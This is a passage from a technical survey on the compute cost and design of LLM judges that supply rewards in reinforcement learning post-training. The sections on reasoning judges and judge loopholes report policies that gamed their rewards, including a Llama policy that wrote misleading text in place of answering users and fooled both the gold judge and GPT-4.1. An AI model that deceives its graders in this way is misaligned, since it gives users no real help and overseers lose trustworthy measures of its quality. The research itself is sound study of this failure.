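To run at the same time as the policy, the judge must either share the policy's GPUs or have its own. According to Gao and colleagues, training systems often reserve a fixed portion of all GPUs for the judge, such as a quarter. This keeps the judge from slowing the policy, but often leaves its GPUs underused, because finished answers arrive a few at a time and the judge processes them in small batches. The GPU reserved for their 7-billion-parameter judge used only 22.6% of its processors on average.

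Reserving fewer GPUs raises that figure, but answers then wait to be judged when many finish together. Reserving GPUs can also slow the policy's generation and training. For example, if the developer reserves 8 GPUs of a 32-GPU cluster for the judge, the policy has only 24 left.

RollPacker, the system that Gao and colleagues built, puts the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. This works in three stages:

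1. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service divides each GPU's processors between the two models, so both can run at once. Neither model would fill the GPU by itself, because fetching data from memory slows both of them down.
2. The system moves most of the judge's layers to the computer's main memory, since the policy needs the GPU's own memory for its parameters and its KV cache.
3. When the judge runs, the system copies each layer back shortly before the judge needs it. The copying happens while the GPU computes the previous layers.

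The first stage made training steps up to 1.25 times faster compared with sharing the GPU without the service. Copying layers during the computation, instead of pausing for each copy, made grading up to 1.4 times faster on the longest answers.

This arrangement suits a judge that writes little. For the longest answers, Gao and colleagues had to keep at least half of the judge's weights off the GPU. Half is about 7 gigabytes for a judge with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. At 60 gigabytes per second, a realistic speed for the connection to main memory, loading that much takes about 0.12 seconds per pass. A judge that reads an answer and gives a short verdict needs few passes, but one that writes 1,000 tokens needs 1,000, which would take about two minutes per batch. A long-reasoning judge is therefore likely to need its weights on the GPU. Sharing the GPU is also risky, because the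 Multi-Process Service doesn't guarantee that one model will keep running if the other crashes.

Gao and colleagues report that grading answers asynchronously sped up training by factors of 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These runs mixed judged questions with mathematics and code, so part of the gain comes from not waiting for slow code tests. The gain probably shrinks for larger policies because they also wrote longer answers, so grading took up a smaller share of each training step.

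### Judging before the rollout ends

On a long task, a judge can start before the agent has finished. SeekJudge grades agents that click and type in ordinary software. After each action, the agent waits for the program to respond, which leaves the policy's GPUs idle. Wan and colleagues use these gaps for the parts of the judgment that don't depend on later actions.

The judge is a single model with 9 billion parameters that fills four roles. As soon as each action is complete, one role compares the screenshots before and after it and records what changed, and another identifies which button or field the agent clicked. These notes form a text timeline of the rollout. Only the last two roles have to wait for the rollout to finish. The third reads the timeline and identifies what information is still missing, and the fourth looks for it in individual screenshots.

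The training program sends each screenshot and action to the judge's server in any order, and the server sorts them and schedules the judgments. The developer doesn't have to change the training code to track unfinished judgments.

Wan and colleagues trained the same policy with and without this overlap. The table shows seconds per round of interaction. Overhead is the time beyond what the policy and the software needed, most of it spent waiting for the judge.

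| Application | Total, judging afterwards | Overhead | Total, judging during the rollout | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 61.0 | 24.1 | 46.6 | 8.1 |
| Impress (presentations) | 55.3 | 20.6 | 48.0 | 9.4 |
| Operating system | 59.2 | 10.2 | 51.8 | 6.2 |
| Average | 58.5 | 18.3 | 48.8 | 7.9 |

The overhead fell by 57% and the total time by 17%. The judge still generates the same notes, so this saves waiting time but not computation.

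The experiment also qualifies Kim and colleagues' objection to judging every step. SeekJudge classifies each step during training, and a run of 75 training steps took about a day on eight A100 GPUs. This is a small run, with 64 rollouts per training step, but it shows that judging every step is feasible with a modest judge on local hardware. The objection is stronger for large commercial models. On the 43 cases where Wan and colleagues compared costs, a judge built on GPT-5.5 cost about a hundred times as much as theirs.

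A judge can do less of its work in advance when the policy is writing an ordinary text answer. It could read the answer as the policy writes it, but reading is already quick compared with writing the critique. The critique usually has to wait until the answer is finished, because a later paragraph may correct an earlier mistake or introduce a new one.

### Reducing the computation itself

The scheduling methods above mostly change when the same judgments run. To reduce the judge's total computation, a developer has to use fewer judgments, fewer tokens per judgment or less computation per token.

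The order of the judge's prompt affects how many tokens the judge has to process, because a cache can reuse text only up to the first point where two prompts differ. If the task comes before the answer, judging 8 rollouts of the same 500-token task, each with a 1,000-token answer, takes 500 + 8 × 1,000 = 8,500 tokens instead of 12,000. If the judge checks one of these answers against ten 30-token criteria in separate calls, placing the criterion after the answer takes 1,500 + 10 × 30 = 1,800 tokens. Placing it between the task and the answer raises the total to 10,800, because the judge has to process the answer again in every call. Wan and colleagues confirmed from their server's logs that each new request in a judgment reused everything in the previous one.

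Having the judge write less saves more time. Weng and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning for criteria with low weights, and in early trials this made no noticeable difference to the rewards. Some criteria may not need written reasoning. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) converts human feedback into yes-or-no questions about single principles, such as whether an answer is clear. In the example above, answering ten such questions with one word each would take about 1,810 tokens per rollout, compared with 11,800 if the judge reasoned for 1,000 tokens about each. This saves many tokens on simple properties, but the judge loses the written checking that helps it find errors in mathematics and code.

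A developer can also do some of the work, such as listing the criteria for judging, once per prompt instead of once per rollout. Weng and colleagues' main runs used about 13,000 prompts and roughly 410,000 rollouts, so each list of criteria served about 32 rollouts. In the team's test, an open model with 397 billion parameters took six hours on 16 H800s to prepare lists for 1,865 prompts. At that rate the full set would need about 670 GPU-hours, roughly as many as the team used to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5, used through its commercial service, took ten minutes for the same prompts. Further training runs on those prompts can reuse the lists, which spreads the preparation over more rollouts.

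Short programs can take over requirements such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, at almost no cost. In a controlled comparison with the same policy, prompts and number of training steps, Weng and colleagues varied only the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Scalar model with 8 billion parameters | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
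| Judge with criteria and an overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Same judge plus programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows precise instructions, and WritingBench tests writing. Adding programs raised the average by 2.1 points, more than half the gain from replacing the scalar model with the judge. On writing, the scalar model did as well as the judge with much less compute per grade. The judge's advantage was almost entirely on IFEval, where it had the criteria for each prompt and the scalar model didn't, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the criteria and how much from the extra compute.

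A faster judge reduces computation and waiting but is usually less accurate. Weng and colleagues' faster judge took 112 seconds less per step than their slower one when both overlapped with the rollouts. With the same criteria and programs, the faster judge scored 78.1 on RewardBench 2 and the slower one 85.1. Over 800 steps, the slower judge would add about 25 hours to the run, which is worthwhile only if its 7-point advantage improves the policy enough.

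## Whether a costlier judge trains a better policy

A judge that scores higher on a benchmark may not train a better policy. Training shifts the policy towards answers that earn higher rewards, and so towards answers the judge overrates, which may be rare in the benchmark. Researchers have to compare policies trained using judges with and without extra reasoning to find out whether the reasoning is worth the extra compute.

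*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained with reasoning judges to policies trained with non-reasoning judges. The policies trained with reasoning judges scored much higher with the model that the study used as its standard of quality, but they did so by deceiving that model.

### A test with a known standard

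The team used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as a "gold" judge. Its scores, from 0 to 9, counted as correct by definition. The team trained smaller judges to imitate it, trained policies on the smaller judges' scores, and then scored those policies with the gold judge. A policy that scored well with its own judge but poorly with the gold judge must have exploited a difference between the two.

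The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 scored answers. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, then went through GRPO with this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that predicts 6 when the gold score is 9 gets a reward of 0.89, and invalid output gets −1. The GRPO stage mostly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed judge outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

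The team then used the judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt. The reward was the judge's expected score.

### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

The team measured static agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Imitating the gold judge raised agreement a great deal, from 41.7 to 87.8 for the 14-billion-parameter model without reasoning. After imitation, judges that reasoned and judges that didn't differed little in agreement, so reasoning looked hardly worth the extra compute.

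The policies told a different story:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies, as scored by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Severe reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High scores, still rising late in training |
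| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High scores, still rising late in training |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while a judge with less than a third of its parameters and 3.8 points less agreement succeeded. The second judge in the table used criteria written by the gold judge, but even this detailed guidance didn't make up for its lack of reasoning.

Non-reasoning judges of every size led to reward hacking. Most policies trained with them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later. A developer planning a short run might therefore stop before the decline, but would need another grader to know when.

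A common remedy for reward hacking is to penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. The team tried four penalty strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and the policy hacked the reward at all four.

Reasoning didn't always prevent a decline either. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked higher and then declined less than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart. A judge therefore seems to need a minimum size as well as reasoning to prevent a decline, and 4 billion parameters was enough in these experiments.

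### How much reasoning, and at what price

To vary the length of the reasoning, the team had the gold judge reason at low, medium or high effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate each version.

| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Raising the judge's effort from low to medium adds 157 tokens and 6.1 points of agreement. Going from medium to high adds 781 tokens for only 3.4 points, so a developer looking only at agreement might stop at medium effort, or 200 tokens. However, policies trained on the high-effort judge did better on average than those trained on the medium-effort judge. Policies trained on the low-effort judge did worst and hacked the reward most severely.

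Agreement and reasoning length rise together in this comparison, so we can't tell which of them helped the policies. The 4-billion-parameter judge offers some evidence that length matters separately. It imitated the gold judge's high-effort reasoning and had about the same agreement as the 8-billion-parameter judge at medium effort, yet it trained stronger policies. If it also writes about 982 tokens after reading 1,500, each judgment takes about 20 trillion operations, compared with 27 trillion for the larger judge at medium effort. It would still take about five times as many sequential steps.

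The high-effort judges took a lot of compute to run. The team used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train the policy and another four to host the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging.

In pairwise judging, each rollout's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the other seven in its group. Training this way took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, and at that rate 1,200 steps would take a month. The 8-billion-parameter judges were 94.8% accurate with reasoning and 90.0% without. As before, the policy trained with the reasoning judge earned high gold scores, while the one trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking. The team tried pairwise judging with only one policy model because of the compute required.

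### The judge had to learn the gold judge's reasoning

The benefit of reasoning disappeared when the judges hadn't imitated the gold judge's reasoning. The team trained judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters through GRPO alone. These judges wrote out reasoning before each score but had learned only from the gold scores. Their agreement was 85.1 and 86.0, close to that of the successful 4-billion-parameter judge, but policies trained on them hacked the reward as those trained on non-reasoning judges did.

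A reasoning model without judge training didn't work well either. With the original Qwen3-4B as the judge, rewards rose quickly, but the policy's scores from the gold judge improved only a little.

This restricts who can use the result, because human preference data usually records which answer someone preferred but not why. A developer with only such labels could use them to train a judge to reason, as with RRM, but that resembles the training that failed here. The developer could instead train the judge to copy a stronger model's reasoning, but then the policy will learn to produce answers that the stronger model rates highly, which may differ from the answers people prefer.

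It isn't clear why imitation made such a difference. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that supervising each step of a judge's reasoning may matter more than supervising only the final score. A judge trained on scores alone can give the right score for the wrong reasons, and those reasons may fail on the unusual answers that a policy produces late in training. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that imitation passes on the gold judge's weaknesses.

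### The policies deceived the gold judge

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge into giving unhelpful answers a high score. All 100 answers the team inspected used the same strategy. The judging prompt already warned about adversarial answers, and the team rewrote it several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

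The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model. Another Llama policy, trained on the pairwise reasoning judge, also learned to mislead the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower.

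A high gold score therefore doesn't show that a policy is more useful. The scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster, probably because the policies had learned strategies like this one. Some of the earlier rise may be real improvement, but measuring it would take human readers or a grader without the gold judge's weakness.

The deception also suggests a less favourable explanation for the success of reasoning judges. Training pushes every policy towards answers that its own judge overrates. If the gold judge doesn't overrate them too, the gold score falls and the hacking is visible. But a judge that has copied the gold judge's reasoning probably makes some of the same mistakes, so answers that exploit them are likely to raise both scores. On this explanation, the extra compute made the judge a closer copy of the gold judge, including its flaws. That would help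 a developer whose gold judge is hard to fool, but the gold judge here, gpt-oss-120b, was not hard to fool.

### Why static accuracy is a poor guide

A judge's average accuracy says little about which of its errors a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with judges that compare solutions to mathematics problems with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no solution at all. For each type of worthless answer, the team calculated an exposure score before training:

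exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this type × probability that the judge accepts them

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% are of one worthless type and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy collects about 3 undeserved rewards per step. If only 0.1% are of another worthless type and the judge accepts 90% of those, the policy collects one undeserved reward every four or five steps. The policy is likely to learn the more frequent type first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

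Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The type that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs.

Static accuracy did worse than guessing at predicting where exploitation would occur. In one comparison, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploitable in all three runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploitable in one of three. These results show that an accurate judge can still have an error that ruins training, but the main test covered only four judges, too few to conclude that accuracy itself is harmful.

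GRPO makes some errors count more than others. If a judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of:

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The advantage is 1.87 on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of answers, and 0.70 on easy ones, where it accepts about 64%. A wrongly accepted answer therefore moves the policy more than twice as much on a hard problem, and all the exploitation occurred on hard problems. A benchmark that averages over easy and hard items would hide this difference.

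Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless answers in the policy's earlier training data, because their small policy almost never produced them on its own. Runs without planted answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The Meta and Yale policies showed exploitation without planted answers, but they trained for up to four times as long. An exposure check requires sampling about 4,000 answers, or 5% of the answers in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, but it covers only the types of answer that a developer thinks to look for.

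### Two cheap judges and a rule for disagreement

A developer can also spend extra compute on a second judge instead of longer reasoning. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges*, using judges that reasoned little or not at all. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions for 100 steps of 64 rollouts. Each question came with a list of criteria, and the judge gave each answer one overall rating. They evaluated the policies on HealthBench, a set of health questions graded against criteria.

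Five judges, each used alone, produced policies that scored between 0.296 and 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. A judge's price was a poor predictor of the policy's score. Using GPT-4o as the judge cost $18.42 in fees and gave a score of 0.335, while GPT-4o-mini gave 0.339 for about $0.99.

The team's method, RaRE, combines GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V3.1. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the system reads its token probabilities to get an expected rating and a variance. The more concentrated a judge's probabilities are, the more weight it gets:

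weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge has an expected rating of 4 with no variance, and the other has an expected rating of 3 with a variance of 1. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 3.67.

If the two ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the system masks the rollout by replacing its reward with the mean reward of the group's unmasked rollouts. This makes the advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from that answer. The table shows how the parts of the method affected the result.

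| Judges | How the system combined them | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | – | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | – | 0.338 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average, with masking | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average, with masking | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Weighted average | 0.330 |
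| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Weighted average, with masking (RaRE) | 0.364 |

RaRE cost $4.46 in fees per run ($0.99 for GPT-4o-mini and $3.47 for DeepSeek), about a quarter of the cost of GPT-4o. The median time to grade a batch rose from 1.01 seconds with GPT-4o-mini alone to 2.06 seconds with RaRE, because RaRE called the judges one after the other. Calling them in parallel would remove much of that delay.

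GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which could favour policies trained with it as a judge. When the team regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, RaRE still led, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for the best policy trained on a single judge.

Several results cast doubt on the size of the gain. Masking helped by 4 points with one pair of judges, but with the other pair, both plain averaging and masking did worse than either judge alone. The result was also sensitive to the masking threshold. On half of HealthBench, RaRE scored 0.365 when it masked differences above 1.2 points, but 0.235 with a threshold of 1.0, which is lower than the untrained model's score on the full test. Such large swings from small changes suggest that training runs vary a lot by chance. The HealthBench confidence intervals don't capture this variation, because they come from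 resampling the results rather than repeating the training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the team trained each policy five times, and RaRE's lead of 0.6 points wasn't statistically significant.

In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the rollouts masked for disagreement. One answer reached the opposite conclusion from the one an essential criterion required, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. GPT-4o-mini was consistently more lenient, so a second rating from it would probably also have been high. A different model can reveal such an error, although masking also discards cases in which one judge correctly identified a problem.

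A length penalty can improve training without extra judging. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, adding a penalty for long answers cut the average answer length by more than half. On a subset of HealthBench with a tighter length limit, the policy's score rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

### Votes or more rollouts?

When a judge's scores vary from one sample to the next, a developer can average several scores per rollout or spend the same money on more rollouts. In a simple model of this choice, each rollout gives a noisy estimate of how the policy should change, and the best split is the one that gives the least noise for a given budget.

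Let σ² be the variance that a single vote adds and τ² the variance that would remain with a noiseless judge, because rollouts differ from one another. A rollout costs c_r and a vote costs c_j. With n rollouts and k votes on each:

noise = (τ² + σ²/k) / n

budget = n × (c_r + k × c_j)

Multiplying the two removes n:

noise × budget = (τ² + σ²/k) × (c_r + k × c_j) = τ²c_r + σ²c_j + k × τ²c_j + σ²c_r/k

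For a fixed budget, the best k makes this product as small as possible. Only the last two terms depend on k, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

k* = (σ/τ) × √(c_r/c_j)

If σ equals τ, one vote is best when a vote takes as much compute as a rollout, and four are best when it takes a sixteenth as much. Because of the square root, the best number of votes stays low even when each vote takes little compute.

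The next table shows the noise at a fixed budget relative to one vote, assuming σ equals τ. The last column uses the earlier worked example with a policy and judge of 8 billion parameters. In that example, each rollout takes 120 trillion operations, including the judge's single reading of the answer, and each 1,000-token vote takes 16 trillion.

| Votes per rollout | Vote costs the same as a rollout | Vote costs a sixteenth | Worked example |
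|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 4.52 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 32 | 8.51 | 1.46 | 2.40 |

In the worked example, three votes work best, reducing the noise by 18%. With 32 votes, the noise is 2.4 times as high as with one, because the money spent on votes could have paid for more rollouts.

The best number of votes also depends on how noisy the judge is. A developer can estimate σ² by scoring the same answers several times and measuring how much each answer's scores vary. The variance of the average scores within a group gives a rough value for τ². If the judge's noise is half as large as the differences between answers (σ/τ = 0.5), the best number of votes in the worked example falls from three to one.

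Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, ran a related experiment on mathematics problems, without a judge's votes. They cut each answer at five points, had the policy finish it k times from each point, and used the share of correct endings to estimate the chance of success from there. They then credited each part of the answer with how much it raised or lowered that estimate. Like adding votes, increasing k makes the estimate less noisy but leaves fewer tokens for new rollouts.

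With four continuations, random variation between them accounted for 4% of the update's mean squared size. If the other 96% is τ², then σ² is 0.16 and σ/τ is about 0.41. One continuation from each of the five points used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the rollout. The formula gives k* = 0.26, so a developer should use the minimum of one. It also predicts that using four per point would take about 2.8 times as many tokens as using one to reach the same noise level.

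The training results followed the same pattern. With the same number of generated tokens, policies trained with one continuation were 8.1 percentage points more accurate than those trained with four, and those trained with two were in between. Ordinary GRPO, which used every token for rollouts and rewarded only the final answer, was another 6.8 points more accurate than the single-continuation version. Ordinary GRPO completed 584 updates with the number of tokens that the four-continuation version used for 50.

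The differences were smaller when measured by time instead of tokens. At equal training time, ordinary GRPO led the version with one continuation by 2.2 points and the version with four by 7.8. GPUs can generate many continuations in one batch, and the policy doesn't train on them, so each token takes less time than a token in a rollout. The same applies to a judge's votes, so c_r and c_j should measure whichever resource is scarce. These results support the formula's logic but don't show how many votes a language-model judge needs, because the continuations were used to grade parts of an answer and the final check was exact.

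The model also treats all rollouts as equally useful, but a developer must choose between more rollouts per prompt and more prompts. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 rollouts per prompt, using 7-billion-parameter policies. For the same number of prompts, larger groups always gave better results. For the same compute, small groups were better at low budgets and large groups at high ones.

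The formula doesn't cover a case created by GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only because of judge noise. Averaging many votes shrinks the differences, but the division scales them back to full size. More votes don't help such a group unless they make the scores exactly equal. A developer could instead skip groups whose scores differ by less than the judge's usual noise.

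A more serious limitation is that the formula covers only random noise. If a judge consistently overrates confident answers by one point, the average of 32 votes is still one point too high, and more rollouts only give the policy more chances to learn to sound confident. Errors of this kind caused the reward hacking in the Meta and Yale experiments. A developer who sees the gold score fall while the judge's score keeps rising should therefore change the judge rather than add votes or rollouts.

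## Calling the expensive judge only on some rollouts

A low-compute grader and an expensive judge often agree, so many of the judge's scores don't change the reward much. Routing uses a rule to send some items to the judge and leave the rest to the low-compute grader. Most rules escalate an item when the grader's confidence is low. This saves a good deal of compute on benchmarks, but during training the policy can drift towards answers that the grader scores wrongly with high confidence.

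### A worked budget

Suppose a cheap grader costs 1 unit per item and a judge costs 20. The grader scores every item, and the judge also reads the 20% on which the grader is least confident:

average cost = 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5

This is a quarter of the cost of judging everything. The accuracy depends on which items the judge receives. Out of 100 items, suppose the grader gets 80 right, and the judge gets 90% right of whatever it receives. The judge then makes 2 errors on its 20 items, and its verdicts replace the grader's:

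correct items = 80 + grader's errors among the escalated items − 2

| How confidence relates to errors | Grader's errors among the 20 escalated items | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader is least confident when it is right | 0 | 78 |
| No relation, as with random routing | 4 | 82 |
| Confidence partly tracks errors | 12 | 90 |
| The grader is least confident on all its errors | 20 | 98 |

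All four cases use 5 units of compute per item. In the third, routing matches the judge's accuracy with a quarter of its compute. Gains in practice are usually smaller, because items that are hard for the grader tend to be harder for the judge too.

The saving also depends on how much compute each judgment takes. In the earlier example with models of 8 billion parameters, a scalar score took 24 trillion operations and a reasoned judgment took 40 trillion. Scoring every rollout and sending a fifth of them to the judge takes an average of 32 trillion per rollout, only 20% less than judging them all. If the judge votes 32 times, the average falls from 536 trillion to 131 trillion. Waiting time falls less than the number of judge calls, because a single judgment takes 1,000 sequential steps. By the same estimates, judging 64 rollouts on one GPU takes 11.3 seconds, while scoring all 64 and judging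 13 takes about 7.6 seconds.

AUROC is a common measure of how well a judge's confidence tracks its errors. It is the probability that a random wrong verdict has lower confidence than a random right one, so a value of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests an inexpensive judge that passes uncertain items to a stronger one, reports an AUROC of 0.84 on pairs matched for style and 0.76 elsewhere. On prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge in the test was near chance but still confident.

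A router can also fail by escalating nearly everything. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the cheap judge agreed with the strong one on only 34% to 66% of items. To keep accuracy high on the judgments it accepted from the cheap judge, the system had to escalate 92% to 100% of all items, so it ran both judges nearly every time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), by contrast, routing matched the best language-model judge on seven sets of material at 6% to 47% of its cost. But the paper's subtitle describes the cheap models as "wrong in the same places" as the expensive ones, and escalation can't correct an error that both make.

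### Measuring how unfamiliar a pair is

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a router that chooses between a reward model and a stronger judge during reinforcement learning. The reward model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,766 labelled pairs, and the judge is DeepSeek-R1.

The first step is to replace scores with comparisons. Adding a constant to all of a scalar model's scores doesn't change its loss, so several copies of the model might score the same answer differently for that reason alone. Their disagreement would then be a poor measure of uncertainty. The constant cancels out in the difference between two answers' scores, so the team's grader reads both answers and predicts that difference directly.

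The training method, RLOO, compares rollouts within a group as GRPO does, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With K rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is:

advantage = r_i − mean reward of the other K − 1 rollouts = mean of (r_i − r_j) over the others

For the scores 9, 3, 3 and 1, the top answer's advantage is its score minus the mean of the other three, 9 − 2.33 = 6.67. Averaging its leads over the others gives the same result, (6 + 6 + 8)/3 = 6.67, so the optimiser needs only the differences between scores.

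The second step measures how far a pair lies from the training data. The grader converts the pair into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a fixed random transformation turns these into features φ. After training, one more pass over the training pairs produces a matrix Σ, which is small in directions that those pairs covered well and large in directions they didn't. With g as the grader's raw output, the formulas are:

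u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀΣφ)

predicted difference = g / u

The uncertainty u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows for unfamiliar ones. If g is 1.3 and u is 1.3, the predicted difference is 1.0. This technique, a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, needs only one pass through the model. It hardly affected accuracy on RewardBench, which was 87.3%, compared with 87.7% for an ordinary pairwise model.

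A predicted difference near zero may mean the two answers are about equally good, which a stronger judge can't change. A high u means the grader was trained on little similar material, so a judge with broader knowledge might do better. The router therefore calls R1 only when u exceeds a threshold, regardless of how close the comparison is.

R1 then reads both answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The team converts this verdict to +2, −2 or 0 and uses it in place of the grader's predicted difference. Suppose the grader predicts that answer A leads B by 0.5 and C by 1.2, and trails D by 0.4. A's advantage is (0.5 + 1.2 − 0.4)/3 = 0.43. If the pair A and D is unfamiliar and R1 prefers A, A's advantage becomes (0.5 + 1.2 + 2)/3 = 1.23, and D's falls by the same 0.8. The policy update multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its advantage, so one call to R1 changes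 how strongly training reinforces two rollouts. Because every win counts as 2, a narrow win has the same effect as a clear one.

### Accuracy at each call rate

For comparison, the team sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to R1. The thresholds led to slightly different call rates on the two benchmarks.

| Pairs sent to R1 (RewardBench / RM-Bench) | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
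|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | – | 68.0 | – |
| 1.9% / 2.0% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 9.2% / 10.7% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24.1% / 26.7% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 42.5% / 44.1% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | – | 88.1 | – |

Using uncertainty to choose which pairs to send to R1 worked better than choosing at random at every call rate. At the highest rate short of judging every pair, this method made a little over two fifths of the calls and achieved 86% of R1's possible gain on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench.

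Counting calls somewhat overstates the router's advantage, because R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending R1 24.1% of pairs chosen by uncertainty took 540 seconds, and sending it 42.5% chosen at random took 541. Accuracy was 90.6% with the router and 89.1% with random selection, a difference of 1.5 points for about the same time.

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts with four rollouts each, which gives about 117,000 pairs of rollouts. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

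| Pairs sent to R1 | Arena-Hard, uncertain pairs | Arena-Hard, random pairs | AlpacaEval 2, uncertain pairs | AlpacaEval 2, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | – | 25.4 | – |
| About 6.5% | 28.9 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.7 |
| About 9% | 28.9 | 27.7 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| About 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 | 26.5 | 26.0 |

Routing by uncertainty did best in every row, but the effects are small. The largest gain on Arena-Hard over training without R1 is 1.7 points, and each score there has a confidence interval of about 2 points either way. Sending 6.5% of pairs to R1 at random seemed to lower the score by 1.6 points, which is more likely to be noise than harm from better labels. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the routed policies scored between 7.63 and 7.71 out of 10, compared with 7.65 without R1. No policy was trained with R1 judging every pair, so the experiment can't show how much of the full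 benefit routing preserves.

### A fast and a slow verdict from one model

Running R1 alongside a small grader requires a second, much larger model. The Fast-Slow Thinking model by Wu and colleagues uses one set of parameters for both jobs. It reads two answers and gives an immediate preference, taken from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its first output token. If that preference is too uncertain, the system appends the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the model reason before it gives a final verdict.

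The model first learned from labelled pairs to give a fast verdict, then learned through GRPO to reason. Without the first stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoned verdicts were 4.3 points less accurate on RewardBench and 4.8 points less accurate on RM-Bench.

Two measures of confidence decide when to reason:

preference gap = |P(A) − P(B)|

token confidence = average of −log P(token) over the 20 likeliest tokens other than A and B

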